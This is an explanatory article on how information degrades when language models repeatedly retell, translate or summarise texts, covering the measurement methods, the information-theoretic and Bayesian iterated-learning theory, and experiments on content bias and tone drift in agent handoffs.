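# Information distortion across chains of language-model retellings

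## What a retelling chain is and how distortion is measured

In a transmission chain, each participant retells a text after seeing only the previous participant's version, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have run these chains with people since the 1930s. More recently, researchers have run them with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because software now routinely passes text from one model to another. By the end of a chain, the text has usually lost details and qualifications, and its tone has drifted toward a default.

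*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, repeatedly translated an English news item into Thai and back. The item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two round trips, the story was nearly intact, though the car was now worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock came loose from it. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. After a hundred, a small car had replaced the bus. This is a single chosen example, from a small model and the most damaging of the six languages tested, so it illustrates distortion but doesn't show how quickly it usually happens.

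### The chain as a process

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write the process as

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *T*(*s*ₜ | *C*)

where *s*ₜ is the text after *t* steps, *C* is an instruction that stays the same throughout, and *T* is the language model, treated as a random process that turns one text into another. The sign ~ means that the next text is one draw from all the outputs the model might give. The chain is the whole sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, use almost the same formula. Each step, in which one model reads a message and writes its successor, is a hop. (A round trip through Thai takes two translations, so the lorry story went through two hundred hops.)

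Each call to the model retains nothing from earlier calls, so only the text carries information from one retelling to the next. If a figure is missing from *s*₅, the model that writes *s*₆ can restore it only by guessing.

What should count as distortion depends heavily on the instruction each model receives. Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", which invites it to select. Perez and colleagues compared three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) required each model to re-issue the complete message, an arrangement known as a relay. A model that drops a percentage has made an error in a relay, but it may be following its instruction if it was told to share the important parts.

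Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Near zero, the same input gives almost the same output every time, so chains that start from the same text stay nearly identical. At higher temperatures, such chains soon diverge, and a researcher needs many of them to distinguish a general tendency from chance. Ghafouri and Ferrara left Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash at its default temperature of 1 and ran 100 separate chains of 100 hops for each starting text.

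Distortion in a retelling chain affects only the text, and the model stays the same throughout. If the model were given the original document again at the hundredth hop, it could retell it as well as it did at the first. This distinguishes retelling from a better-known concern, usually called model collapse, in which developers train new models on text that older models wrote and the rarer kinds of content gradually vanish from the new models' output. Model collapse damages the model itself, so it affects everything the model writes afterwards.

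### How agent systems create chains

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and often other agents. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) lists the occasions when such systems have to compress information into a short text for a successor. A model can read only so much at once, so when a long job outgrows that limit, the system replaces the history with a summary. In a common design, the model writes each new summary from the previous one and the events since. Compression also happens when a sub-agent reports back or when one agent takes over another's unfinished work. A handoff is the point at which a written account replaces the full history.

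Delegation adds hops in both directions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these tools, describes how Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code passes some research tasks to a sub-agent. If that sub-agent briefs another, the request takes two hops down and the findings take two hops back up. Zeng describes multi-agent systems in general as relay systems, in which planners, executors and reviewers re-encode the important information at every boundary.

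Few of these are pure chains as the formula defines them. A running summary adds new material at each hop, and a sub-agent may have access to files that its manager never mentioned. The pure chain isolates one part of what happens in these cases.

### Human origins of the method

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method, which he called serial reproduction, in the 1932 book *Remembering*. Bartlett's interest was social. According to the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 printing), a story or design passed from person to person ends in a "conventionalised form", which varies so much between groups that it can be used to tell them apart.

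Allport and Postman brought the method closer to measurement in their 1945 essay on rumour, reprinted in the anthology *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). Six or seven volunteers waited in a side room. The first came in and heard a description of a picture that only the audience could see, containing about twenty details, then repeated it to the second, who repeated it to the third, and so on. The audience compared each version with the picture. Although the volunteers were told to be as accurate as they could, about 70% of the details were gone after five or six tellings. Allport and Postman sorted the changes into three kinds. Leveling is the loss of detail. Sharpening is the prominence that the few remaining details gain, sometimes through exaggeration, as when one man in the picture became four. Assimilation is change toward what the teller expects. For example, a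 Red Cross truck loaded with explosives usually became one carrying medical supplies, and kilometres on a signpost became miles.

Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how ideas and skills change as people copy them, began using the design again in the early 2000s. In the typical version, described by Acerbi (2022) in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a short story passes from one participant to the next and the experimenter tracks how it changes. According to the review by Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, such chains tend to favour negative, social and stereotype-consistent information, and language models asked to summarise the same stories show many of the same biases.

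Critics have long questioned whether the method reflects how people pass on information in real life. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour outside the laboratory and found no distortion. Allport and Postman had noted that their volunteers could not question the person telling them the story, as people normally can. Derex and colleagues report a related complaint, that people usually learn from several sources. These objections seem weaker for software, because in the simplest agent systems a model receives one message from one sender and cannot ask what it meant.

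### Three kinds of change

"Distortion" covers at least three things. The simplest is omission, where the retelling leaves out something in the source. The second is alteration, where the retelling states something the source did not, whether by changing a figure, swapping who did what to whom, or adding an event. The third is movement toward a default, where a property of the whole text, such as its tone or how certain it sounds, shifts toward a typical value. When texts move toward the same value from different starting points, that value is called an attractor, a term Perez and colleagues took from cultural attraction theory.

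Establishing an attractor requires chains that start from different texts. A cautious text that grows more confident might be moving toward moderate confidence or total certainty, and only chains that start from overconfident texts can show which. Perez and colleagues therefore chose twenty starting texts that covered the range of each property they meant to track.

The categories overlap. If "the budget is likely to increase" becomes "the budget will increase" in the next version, the model has both omitted a hedge (a word or phrase marking a claim as uncertain) and altered the claim. If the same thing happens across many texts, it is also part of a drift in tone. The distinction between omission and alteration still matters in practice, because a reader can notice that a cost is missing and ask for it, but cannot tell from the report alone that a stated cost is wrong.

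### Measures and what they miss

The most direct way to measure distortion is to list the elements of a text and check which remain after each hop. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news story about library renovations and marked 26 elements in it, such as names, sums, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. Element survival is the share of elements still present after a given hop, and the half-life of a kind of element is the number of hops after which half the elements of that kind are gone. The list is useful because it shows which kinds of information disappear first.

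However, a list drawn up in advance misses anything a retelling adds. The paper *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* makes this criticism of an earlier comparison of human and ChatGPT retellings, which scored only what the retellings kept from the original and found a tilt toward negative content. The later paper also counted what the retellings added, had human raters judge each retelling as a whole, and found that the emotional tone stayed stable. It tentatively suggests that the difference in method explains the disagreement.

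A list's usefulness also depends on the test for whether an element is present. The crudest test searches for the exact words. In the lorry story, the figure 50,000 remains through all hundred round trips, so a word search would score it as preserved every time, even though it starts as the value of a car, becomes a fine and ends as compensation.

Zeng's experiment scored the same messages by word search and by question-answering recall, and it shows how much the two measures can differ. Each message began as a brief built from twelve invented facts, such as who is responsible for a task or when something is due. After each hop, a separate model, the grader, read only the current message and answered twelve questions, and a program compared the answers with the facts. The facts were invented so that the grader could not rely on general knowledge, and the same grader was used throughout so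 that its reading errors would not be mistaken for differences between chains. With a strong model retelling, recall after six hops was 8.3 points higher by questions than by word search in one message format, because word search counted harmless rewording as loss. With a weak model, recall was 3 to 5 points lower by questions than by word search in three of the five formats. Zeng interprets this as a sign that the messages kept the words but lost the relations between them. Word search can therefore understate or overstate recall, depending on the quality of the model doing the retelling.

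Question-answering recall measures only the facts that the questions cover, and a simple score counts a wrong answer the same as a missing one. Liu's design addresses the second problem by testing notes about small invented game worlds with 323 multiple-choice questions whose options include "the note does not say". The design therefore scores each fact as right, wrong or absent, which distinguishes alteration from omission.

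Checks of atomic facts work in the opposite direction. Mohamed and colleagues used FActScore, a method that splits the retelling into small separate statements and has a judge model check each of them against the original. In effect:

- element survival = source facts still in the retelling ÷ all source facts
- FActScore = statements the source supports ÷ all statements in the retelling

The added explosion lowers the FActScore but doesn't affect element survival. Shortening the lorry story to "A lorry driver was fined" gives a perfect FActScore by this definition, even though the slabs, the bend and the car are gone. A chain that mostly deletes details will therefore score much better on FActScore than on a survival count, so comparisons between experiments should take into account which measure each one used.

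Embedding similarity avoids lists altogether. An embedding model converts a text into a long row of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Now take two sentences:

> The repairs may cost 2% more than planned.
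>
> The repairs will cost 20% more than planned.

The two statements share a topic and six of their eight words, but the difference between them would matter to anyone drawing up a budget. Embeddings are poor at detecting such differences. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of this weakness to the standard notion of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and ignores negation.

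Measurements on real sentence pairs support this. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between a long sentence saying that grant money "may" be available and a copy saying that it "may very well" be. Negating one of the two raises the score to 0.98. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a widely used embedding model, to compare sentences with "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on numbers, using questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the figure, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the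 question 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. These failures are partly due to training. When Truong and colleagues trained MPNet further on negated and hedged sentences, the score for the hoax sentence fell to 0.39.

In a chain, high similarity mainly means that the text is still on topic. After a hundred hops, Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story had a similarity of about 0.78 to the original, even though only 34% of its elements were left and it had shrunk to about 50 words.

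Researchers use automatic scores for tone. Perez and colleagues measured toxicity with a trained classifier, positivity with a standard sentiment tool, and difficulty with the Gunning-Fog index, a formula based on sentence length and the share of hard words. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted marker words and phrases per hundred words, including phrases that attribute a view to someone, such as "some argue". They also had a language model rate texts on a five-point scale. None of these scores measures whether the content is correct, so a text's positivity score can stay the same even if every fact in it changes.

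Word counts can also miss hedging. Truong and colleagues cite a sentence from earlier work, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses doubt without using a hedge word. A model acting as judge can in principle catch such cases, but its scores are noisy. When Ghafouri and Ferrara's judge rated how far a text presented an issue as an abstract framework, its scores for the starting point had a standard deviation of 0.65 on the five-point scale. All hundred chains in that experiment began from the same text, so the spread presumably came from the judge. Noise of that size has little effect on an average over a hundred chains, but it makes the score of any single retelling unreliable.

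## Theory: why chains lose information and settle on defaults

An inequality from information theory limits how much of a source can survive a chain of retellings, but it does not determine what replaces the lost material. The most developed theory of what replaces it comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns them from the last.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Write MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ) for the mutual information between a source text and its *n*th retelling. If each model sees only the previous text, then

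MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ₊₁) ≤ MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ)

This is the data processing inequality. In words, a retelling never holds more information about the source than the text its model worked from. The proof splits the information that two successive retellings jointly hold about the source in two ways:

MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁) = MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ) + MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ₊₁ | *s*ₙ)

MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁) = MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ₊₁) + MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₊₁)

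The last term in the first line is the information about *s*₀ that the newer text adds to the older one. It is zero because the model had only the older text to draw on. The last term in the second line cannot be negative, so MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ₊₁) cannot exceed MI(*s*₀; *s*ₙ).

Suppose a source states whether a customer has paid an invoice, both answers are equally likely, and each hop has a 10% chance of reversing the answer. The source carries one bit of information. After one hop the message is right 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits. After five hops it is right 66% of the time and carries 0.08 bits, and after ten it is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

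A model may still guess a lost figure correctly, which is consistent with the inequality because it concerns averages over many possible sources. A model can also use general knowledge to repair some errors. If one hop makes Lyon the capital of France, the next may well restore Paris. But a reader could have supplied "Paris" without the message, so the name carried almost no information. By contrast, once the name of the person handling a particular delivery is lost, a model cannot recover it from its training.

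The inequality no longer applies once a later stage sees the source again, because its output then depends on more than the previous message. Giving a stage both the source and the previous message is called re-grounding. In Liu's game worlds, chains of agents learned less than a single agent that kept its whole history. In the worlds where chains lost the most, letting the writer of each note read the full record recovered 70% to 82% of that loss without making the notes longer.

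Nor does the inequality fix a rate of loss. A hop that copies its input exactly loses nothing, and Zeng found that a strong model told to pass on everything still preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops. (Zeng also cites work that derives mutual-information limits for pipelines of agents that delegate to one another.)

Mutual information is also a poor measure of usefulness because it doesn't weight facts by how much a reader needs them. A one-paragraph summary of a forty-page report may be more useful to a busy reader than the full report, even though it loses nearly all of the information. An encrypted copy of the report keeps all the information but is useless to anyone without the key.

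### Why learners return to their prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who each infer a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produce sentences for the next. Each learner has the same prior, *p*(*h*), which gives the probability of each hypothesis *h* before any evidence. On seeing data *d*, the learner applies Bayes' rule to get the posterior, the updated probabilities:

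*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling from the posterior. It uses that hypothesis to generate new data.

Under these conditions the chain ends up at the prior. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, give a short proof, which runs as follows in simplified form. Suppose that at some hop the hypotheses already follow the prior. The data then appear with probability *p*(*d*), and the next learner holds hypothesis *h* with probability

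Σ *p*(*h* | *d*) *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)

where the sums run over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not simply cycle between them, a standard theorem about such processes guarantees that it approaches this distribution from every starting point.

A small example shows how this happens. A project is either on schedule or late, and every learner's prior gives "on schedule" a probability of 0.8. Each learner reads a one-word report, samples a belief from the posterior, and writes a report that matches the belief 90% of the time. A learner who reads "late" believes that the project is on schedule with probability

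(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

For a learner who reads "on schedule", the same calculation gives 0.97. If the chain starts with someone who believes that the project is late, the next learner believes that it is on schedule with probability 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 0.97 ≈ 0.37. Continuing in this way gives the following probabilities of believing "on schedule":

| Hops | Chain started on "late" | Chain started on "on schedule" |
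|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After five hops, the starting belief makes a difference of only four percentage points. Each learner correctly follows Bayes' rule in weighing one report against the prior, but across the chain the prior gets counted again at every hop.

Clearer messages slow the drift but don't change where it ends. If the reports were right 99% of the time, a chain started on "late" would need about fifty hops to get as far as this one gets in five. Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations with 260 possible languages. The chain visited the languages in proportion to their prior probabilities whether each learner saw one, three or ten examples, but with ten, some languages dominated for hundreds of generations.

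In a retelling chain, the text plays the role of the data. Once the learners' beliefs follow the prior, the texts are what learners would write after drawing a belief from the prior. For language models, the theory therefore predicts that a long enough chain will produce the kind of text the model would write from its instruction alone, with no source. Real chains can stop well short of this. For example, Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story still held some of its original details after a hundred hops. A chain may also enter a state that it never leaves, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. If there are several sinks, the outcome depends on the starting point.

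The outcome also depends on how learners choose between beliefs. Suppose each learner in the project example always adopts the more probable belief instead of sampling. If reports are right 90% of the time, every learner believes the report, and the chain eventually spends half its time on each belief, whatever the prior. If reports are right less than 80% of the time, the prior outweighs any report, and every learner believes that the project is on schedule. Learners who maximise in this way can therefore ignore the prior or exaggerate it, depending on how informative the messages are.

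Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that a chain can preserve what it transmits if training sessions grow slightly and steadily longer. That remedy is of little use in a chain of summaries, which are meant to be short.

### Tests on language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, the model read a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and that prediction, and the model predicted again. Each task had 100 chains of 12 steps. For six everyday quantities, including lifespans, film takings and cake baking times, the most common answers matched those from earlier chains run with people, although the researchers had to compare graphs by eye. This supports the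 theory in a simpler setting than retelling, because a program with a known rule generated each new message and GPT-4 only made predictions.

Their coin-toss result has another possible explanation. When GPT-4 estimated how often a coin would land heads, the chains moved toward "almost always" or "almost never", as chains of people do. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that this can happen without any belief in biased coins. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it has seen, so that seven heads in ten tosses becomes an estimate of 70%. The program then simulates ten new tosses at 70%, and the proportion changes at random from hop to hop. Once a chain reaches zero or ten heads, it stays there, so every chain eventually ends at an extreme. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

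One test is to vary the starting value, because the final distribution of a chain that samples from a posterior shouldn't depend on where it began. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on coin tosses because its final distribution did depend on the starting value. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B passed, and the Claude models' estimates centred on one half. All the models passed on lifespans. The same model can therefore behave like a Bayesian sampler on one task and not on another, and a stable end state alone isn't evidence of a prior.

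In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued for a stronger effect. They modelled language models as learners that adopt the most probable hypothesis, and argued that a chain of such learners settles on a single hypothesis favoured by the prior instead of spreading over the whole prior. As the project example shows, this happens only if the messages are weak enough for the prior to outweigh them.

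To test the idea, the researchers gave four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, puzzles about which of five objects turned on a light. Each model inferred a rule from a few examples and wrote new examples for its successor. The probability distribution over the 243 possible rules gradually concentrated on almost a single rule, faster at lower temperatures. The researchers then planted a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Over successive generations, the models became more likely to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light, especially when the examples gave weak evidence about the true rule.

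In a second task, models invented acronyms. Models tend to prefer common words, and when four to ten of the twenty starting acronyms were common words, at least 92% of the acronyms were common words by the end. The share reached only 44% when two of the starting acronyms were common words.

Checking against the source reduced the information loss. In chains of an older GPT-3.5 version without any checks, the final rule explained on average 4.8 of the eight examples that the first model had seen. The average rose to 7.0 when the model checked each new rule against those examples, and to 7.7 when an external program did the checking. The data processing inequality did not apply to the chains with checks, because every generation had access to the source.

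Researchers dispute whether models have a "prior" in the required sense. A Bayesian who has seen fifty tosses of a coin learns nothing by imagining more of them, so their prediction should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this by having models continue such sequences. Most stayed close to the Bayesian standard over 25 imagined tosses, but departures were more frequent over 100. Falck and colleagues also found violations with other kinds of data, and concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. Their tests used simple artificial data and models up to GPT-4, so they don't measure how far retelling by a current model departs from the theory.

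The general pattern may not require learners to be strictly Bayesian. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that chains of non-Bayesian learners behave in qualitatively similar ways. It also replaces the general notion of a prior with more specific tendencies, such as a bias toward frequent forms that comes from training models to predict the next word. It therefore seems reasonable to expect drift toward what is typical for a language model, but not to rely on the exact distribution or speed that the Bayesian model predicts.

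### Attractors as fixed points

Perez and colleagues avoid the question of priors by defining an attractor through the texts alone. They score a property such as positivity in each starting text and again at the end of its chain, then fit a straight line through the results:

final = *I* + *s* × initial

Here *I* is the intercept and *s* the slope. To predict what a second chain of the same length would do, they put the final value back into the formula as the new initial value. A value that the formula leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Setting *x* = *I* + *sx* gives

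*x*\* = *I* / (1 − *s*)

and after *k* chains the predicted value is *x*\* + *s*ᵏ(*x*₀ − *x*\*). If *s* lies between −1 and 1, the second term shrinks toward zero. Perez and colleagues call *x*\* the attractor's position and 1 − *s* its strength.

With *I* = 1.2 and *s* = 0.4, the attractor's position is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 and its strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 7 moves to 4.0, then 2.8, then 2.32. One that starts at 1 moves to 1.6, then 1.84, then 1.94. Each step closes 60% of the remaining distance to 2. The project example follows the same formula, with *I* = 0.374, *s* = 0.532 and one hop per application, which puts its attractor at the prior of 0.8.

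Strength depends on chain length. The chains in this experiment had fifty hops, so if the pull is steady, a strength of 0.6 means each hop closes less than 2% of the remaining distance. The same process measured after ten hops would have a strength of 0.17.

A slope below 1 does not prove that texts are moving toward anything, because errors in the initial scores also flatten the line. Suppose a property never changes, so the true slope is 1. If the starting texts really differ by a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted slope will be about

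1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

The formula then gives an attractor of strength 0.2 at the average score of the starting texts. This happens because some texts score high partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the final score. A tool that always gives the same text the same score can have this problem too. For example, if it reacts to particular words, rewording will shift its score even when the tone is the same.

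Perez and colleagues checked their method by estimating attractor positions from the first ten hops and comparing them with the texts after fifty. This tests whether the extrapolation works, but a spurious attractor at the starting average could pass, since that average would not have moved. Repeating the experiment with starting texts that have a different average would be more convincing, because a real attractor should stay where it is while one produced by noise should move with the sample. A consistent shift in the average score is also good evidence, because random error has no preferred direction.

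The slope also doesn't measure how tightly the final texts cluster. Chains that ended at completely random values would have a slope of zero, and so the maximum strength of 1, even though their texts had not converged. A straight line with a slope below 1 also has only one fixed point, so it can't represent a property that settles at either of two values.

### Why losses slow down

Tone scores can rise or fall along a chain, but a lost detail rarely comes back. In the simplest model of this loss, every detail has the same chance *p* of surviving each retelling, so the expected share left after *n* retellings is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9, 59% would remain after five retellings, 35% after ten and almost nothing after a hundred.

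Now suppose that a text has 26 elements, of which 9 are durable and never disappear, while the other 17 have a half-life of two hops. The expected number left is

9 + 17 × 2^(−*n*/2)

The table compares this mixture with two versions of uniform decay, one that matches the mixture's survival at hop 4 and one that matches it at hop 100.

| Hops | Mixture | Uniform, *p* = 0.845 | Uniform, *p* = 0.989 |
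|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |

With a mixture of fragile and durable elements, retention falls quickly and then levels off, a pattern that a uniform decay rate cannot produce. Most elements are fragile at the start, and the first hop removes 19% of all elements. By hop 10, almost all the survivors are durable, so the next hop removes less than 2%. The loss rate drops because most of the fragile elements are already gone, even though each element's chance of surviving a hop stays the same.

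This makes short tests misleading. Someone who measured only the first hop of the mixture and assumed uniform decay would expect about 3 elements to remain after ten hops, when the true figure is 9.5. Someone who measured only a text that had already passed through many hops would find almost no loss, and might wrongly conclude that a fresh document would also lose little.

A plateau could form because some elements are durable or because the text gets shorter, since a model asked for the important parts of a fifty-word message may have little left to cut. Repeated chains from the same source can help separate these explanations. If the same elements survive in nearly every chain, their content or wording probably protects them. If the survivors vary, the shortness of the text is the more likely cause. "Never disappears" is also a simplification, because nine elements with a half-life of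 a thousand hops would still number more than eight after a hundred.

### A bound on errors across tool calls

Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) study how errors add up when one agent makes a series of calls to outside tools, such as a database, in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They score the distortion in the response at each step *t* as Δₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that combines missing or wrong facts with embedding distance. The total distortion over *T* calls is *D*(*T*) = Δ₁ + … + Δ_T.

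Their proof follows the best forecast of the final total as each response comes in. This forecast is a martingale, because if an agent's next response could be expected to raise it, the forecast should already have been higher. A standard result, Azuma's inequality, limits how far a martingale can wander if no single step can move it much. From this they prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the total exceeds its expected value by less than

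(1 + *C*) √(2*T* ln(1/η)), where *C* = α / (1 − β*B*)

The three constants describe how errors spread. *B* is the largest number of later queries that one response can directly influence, β is the share of that influence that remains after each further step, and α, which is at most 1, limits how strongly a change in one response disturbs later ones. The proof requires β*B* to be less than 1, so that the effects of any one response fade.

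Fan and colleagues conclude that errors grow steadily and not exponentially. Part of this follows from the scoring, since each call adds at most 1 to the total distortion, so the total after *T* calls cannot exceed *T*. Their bound also limits only how far the total deviates from its expected value, which can itself be high. In their main experiment, which used small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tools that always returned the same stored answers, the distortion was about 0.5 per call, half the maximum. Scoring by embedding distance alone reduced the measured distortion by 80% without changing the agent's answers.

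The bound is also loose for short runs. Even if the responses did not influence one another, the allowance for ten calls at 95% confidence would be 7.7. Adding this to an expected total of about 5 gives more than 10, the highest total possible. With α = 1, *B* = 1 and β = 0.7 (its value in the main experiment), the bound would rule out nothing until the agent had made about 450 calls.

The assumption that a response's influence fades over later steps fits tool calls better than retelling. Each tool call can bring in correct information, and Fan and colleagues score each response against the facts expected at that step. In a pure retelling chain, the effect of an omission may not fade at all. Their advice to re-ground about every nine calls also depends on fading influence, because with β = 0.7 the influence of a response falls below 5% after nine steps.

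## Experiments on tone and wording: movement toward a default

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested whether ChatGPT favours the same kinds of content as people when retelling stories, using material from five earlier experiments with human chains. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten each story, allowed it to leave information out, and had it summarise its own summary twice more. The product experiment had a slightly different set-up. They registered their hypotheses in advance, ran five chains per experiment, and recorded which pieces of the original information remained after each step. ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people in all five experiments.

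| Material | Content that ChatGPT kept more often | Advantage in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| A couple's dinner party | Details that fit gender stereotypes (the wife cooks) over details that don't (she goes out for drinks) | 6 points |
| A flight to Australia | Negative events over positive ones | 12 points |
| A student's life | Social information (an affair with a professor) over other facts (waking up late) | 32 points |
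| Product reports | Threats (a shoe strap that can sprain ankles) over other statements | 52 points |
| Two invented creation myths | Negative, social and biologically odd content over the rest | 8 points |

The flight story also contains ambiguous details, such as a man who takes an old woman's bag and could be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved these negatively, as people had. But it kept gossip more often than other social information, whereas people kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, while people in the early steps were better at passing on details that broke the stereotype.

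Most of the change came in the first summary, and the next two largely repeated it, so these biases can appear without a chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute them to the human-written text on which the model was trained. However, three of the five experiments used only one story each, and ChatGPT's summaries of the same story varied little, so a detail may have survived because it was essential to the plot rather than because it was negative or social.

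### Tone over fifty hops

A model can keep the worst events in a story and still describe them in milder words, so a preference for negative content doesn't determine how the tone will change. Perez and colleagues measured tone directly, over much longer chains. The six models they used were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, small (8B) and large (70B) versions of Llama 3 from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral. Their twenty source texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. They tested three instructions and ran five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains of fifty hops each. They scored toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every hop.

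One of the comments was an angry message calling someone who had belittled the writer's service in Vietnam an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it fifty times, the writer was still ending a friendship over a false accusation and disrespectful remarks about Vietnam, but the insults had become "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". The chain ended in general advice about forming authentic relationships when the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, and in a tribute to a dead friend when the instruction was to continue it.

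In the full results, attractor strength, which is one minus the slope of the line relating final scores to initial ones, was again highest for "continue", lower for "take inspiration" and lowest for "rephrase". The difference from "rephrase" had a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the difference with 95% probability under the statistical model) of 0.22 to 0.42 for "continue" and 0.04 to 0.24 for "take inspiration". Part of this pattern comes from the design, because the "continue" instruction asked for only the new text. The source was therefore usually gone after one hop, and later texts were not constrained by it.

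To isolate the effect of freedom to change a text, Perez and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite texts with changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction grew with the permitted amount of change for every property except length. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an earlier experiment in which rumours passed through fifteen agents with little distortion. The agents had been told to be as accurate as possible. The PIMMUR researchers repeated the experiment without that phrase and concluded that the high fidelity came from the prompt.

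Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Its scores fell quickly to a narrow peak near zero, whereas positivity kept roughly its original spread under "rephrase". Under the looser instructions, positivity settled roughly 0.1 to 0.5 higher on a scale from −1 to 1. The toxicity estimate probably rests on few texts, because the five social media comments were the only texts the researchers chose to cover a range of toxicity, and the abstracts and news articles presumably began near zero. The estimate held up in a check with 100 source texts, run only on Llama 3 8B.

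For both Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters by the end of the chains. A straight-line fit cannot represent this split, so the estimated attractor may lie between the clusters, at a value few texts have.

Perez and colleagues also conclude that attractor positions differ between models. Their statistics clearly support this only for positivity, where Llama 3 8B settled lower than four of the other five models. Their plots also suggest differences in length, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortening texts on average and GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthening them. The statistical analysis showed no clear difference in length, apparently because its prior was scaled to effects of about one unit for every property. One unit is a reasonable scale for positivity, but for length it is a single character. The intervals for length are about as wide as the prior alone would produce,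 so the data barely affected them.

Some of the pull comes from fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The researchers compared Mixtral and Llama 3 70B with their base versions, which lack this training. Fine-tuning lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It also strengthened the pull toward the attractor for toxicity and weakened the pull toward the one for difficulty. The attractors for toxicity and positivity barely moved, which suggests that the base models already tended toward inoffensive text. Perez and colleagues suggest that the selection of training data may explain this tendency.

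In tests with Llama 3 8B, raising the temperature strengthened attraction under the stricter instructions, "rephrase" and "take inspiration", but not under "continue". The researchers attribute this to randomness loosening a strict instruction but adding little to one that is already loose. However, random movement also raises the measured strength of attraction, so the result doesn't show that chains at high temperature gather more closely around a default.

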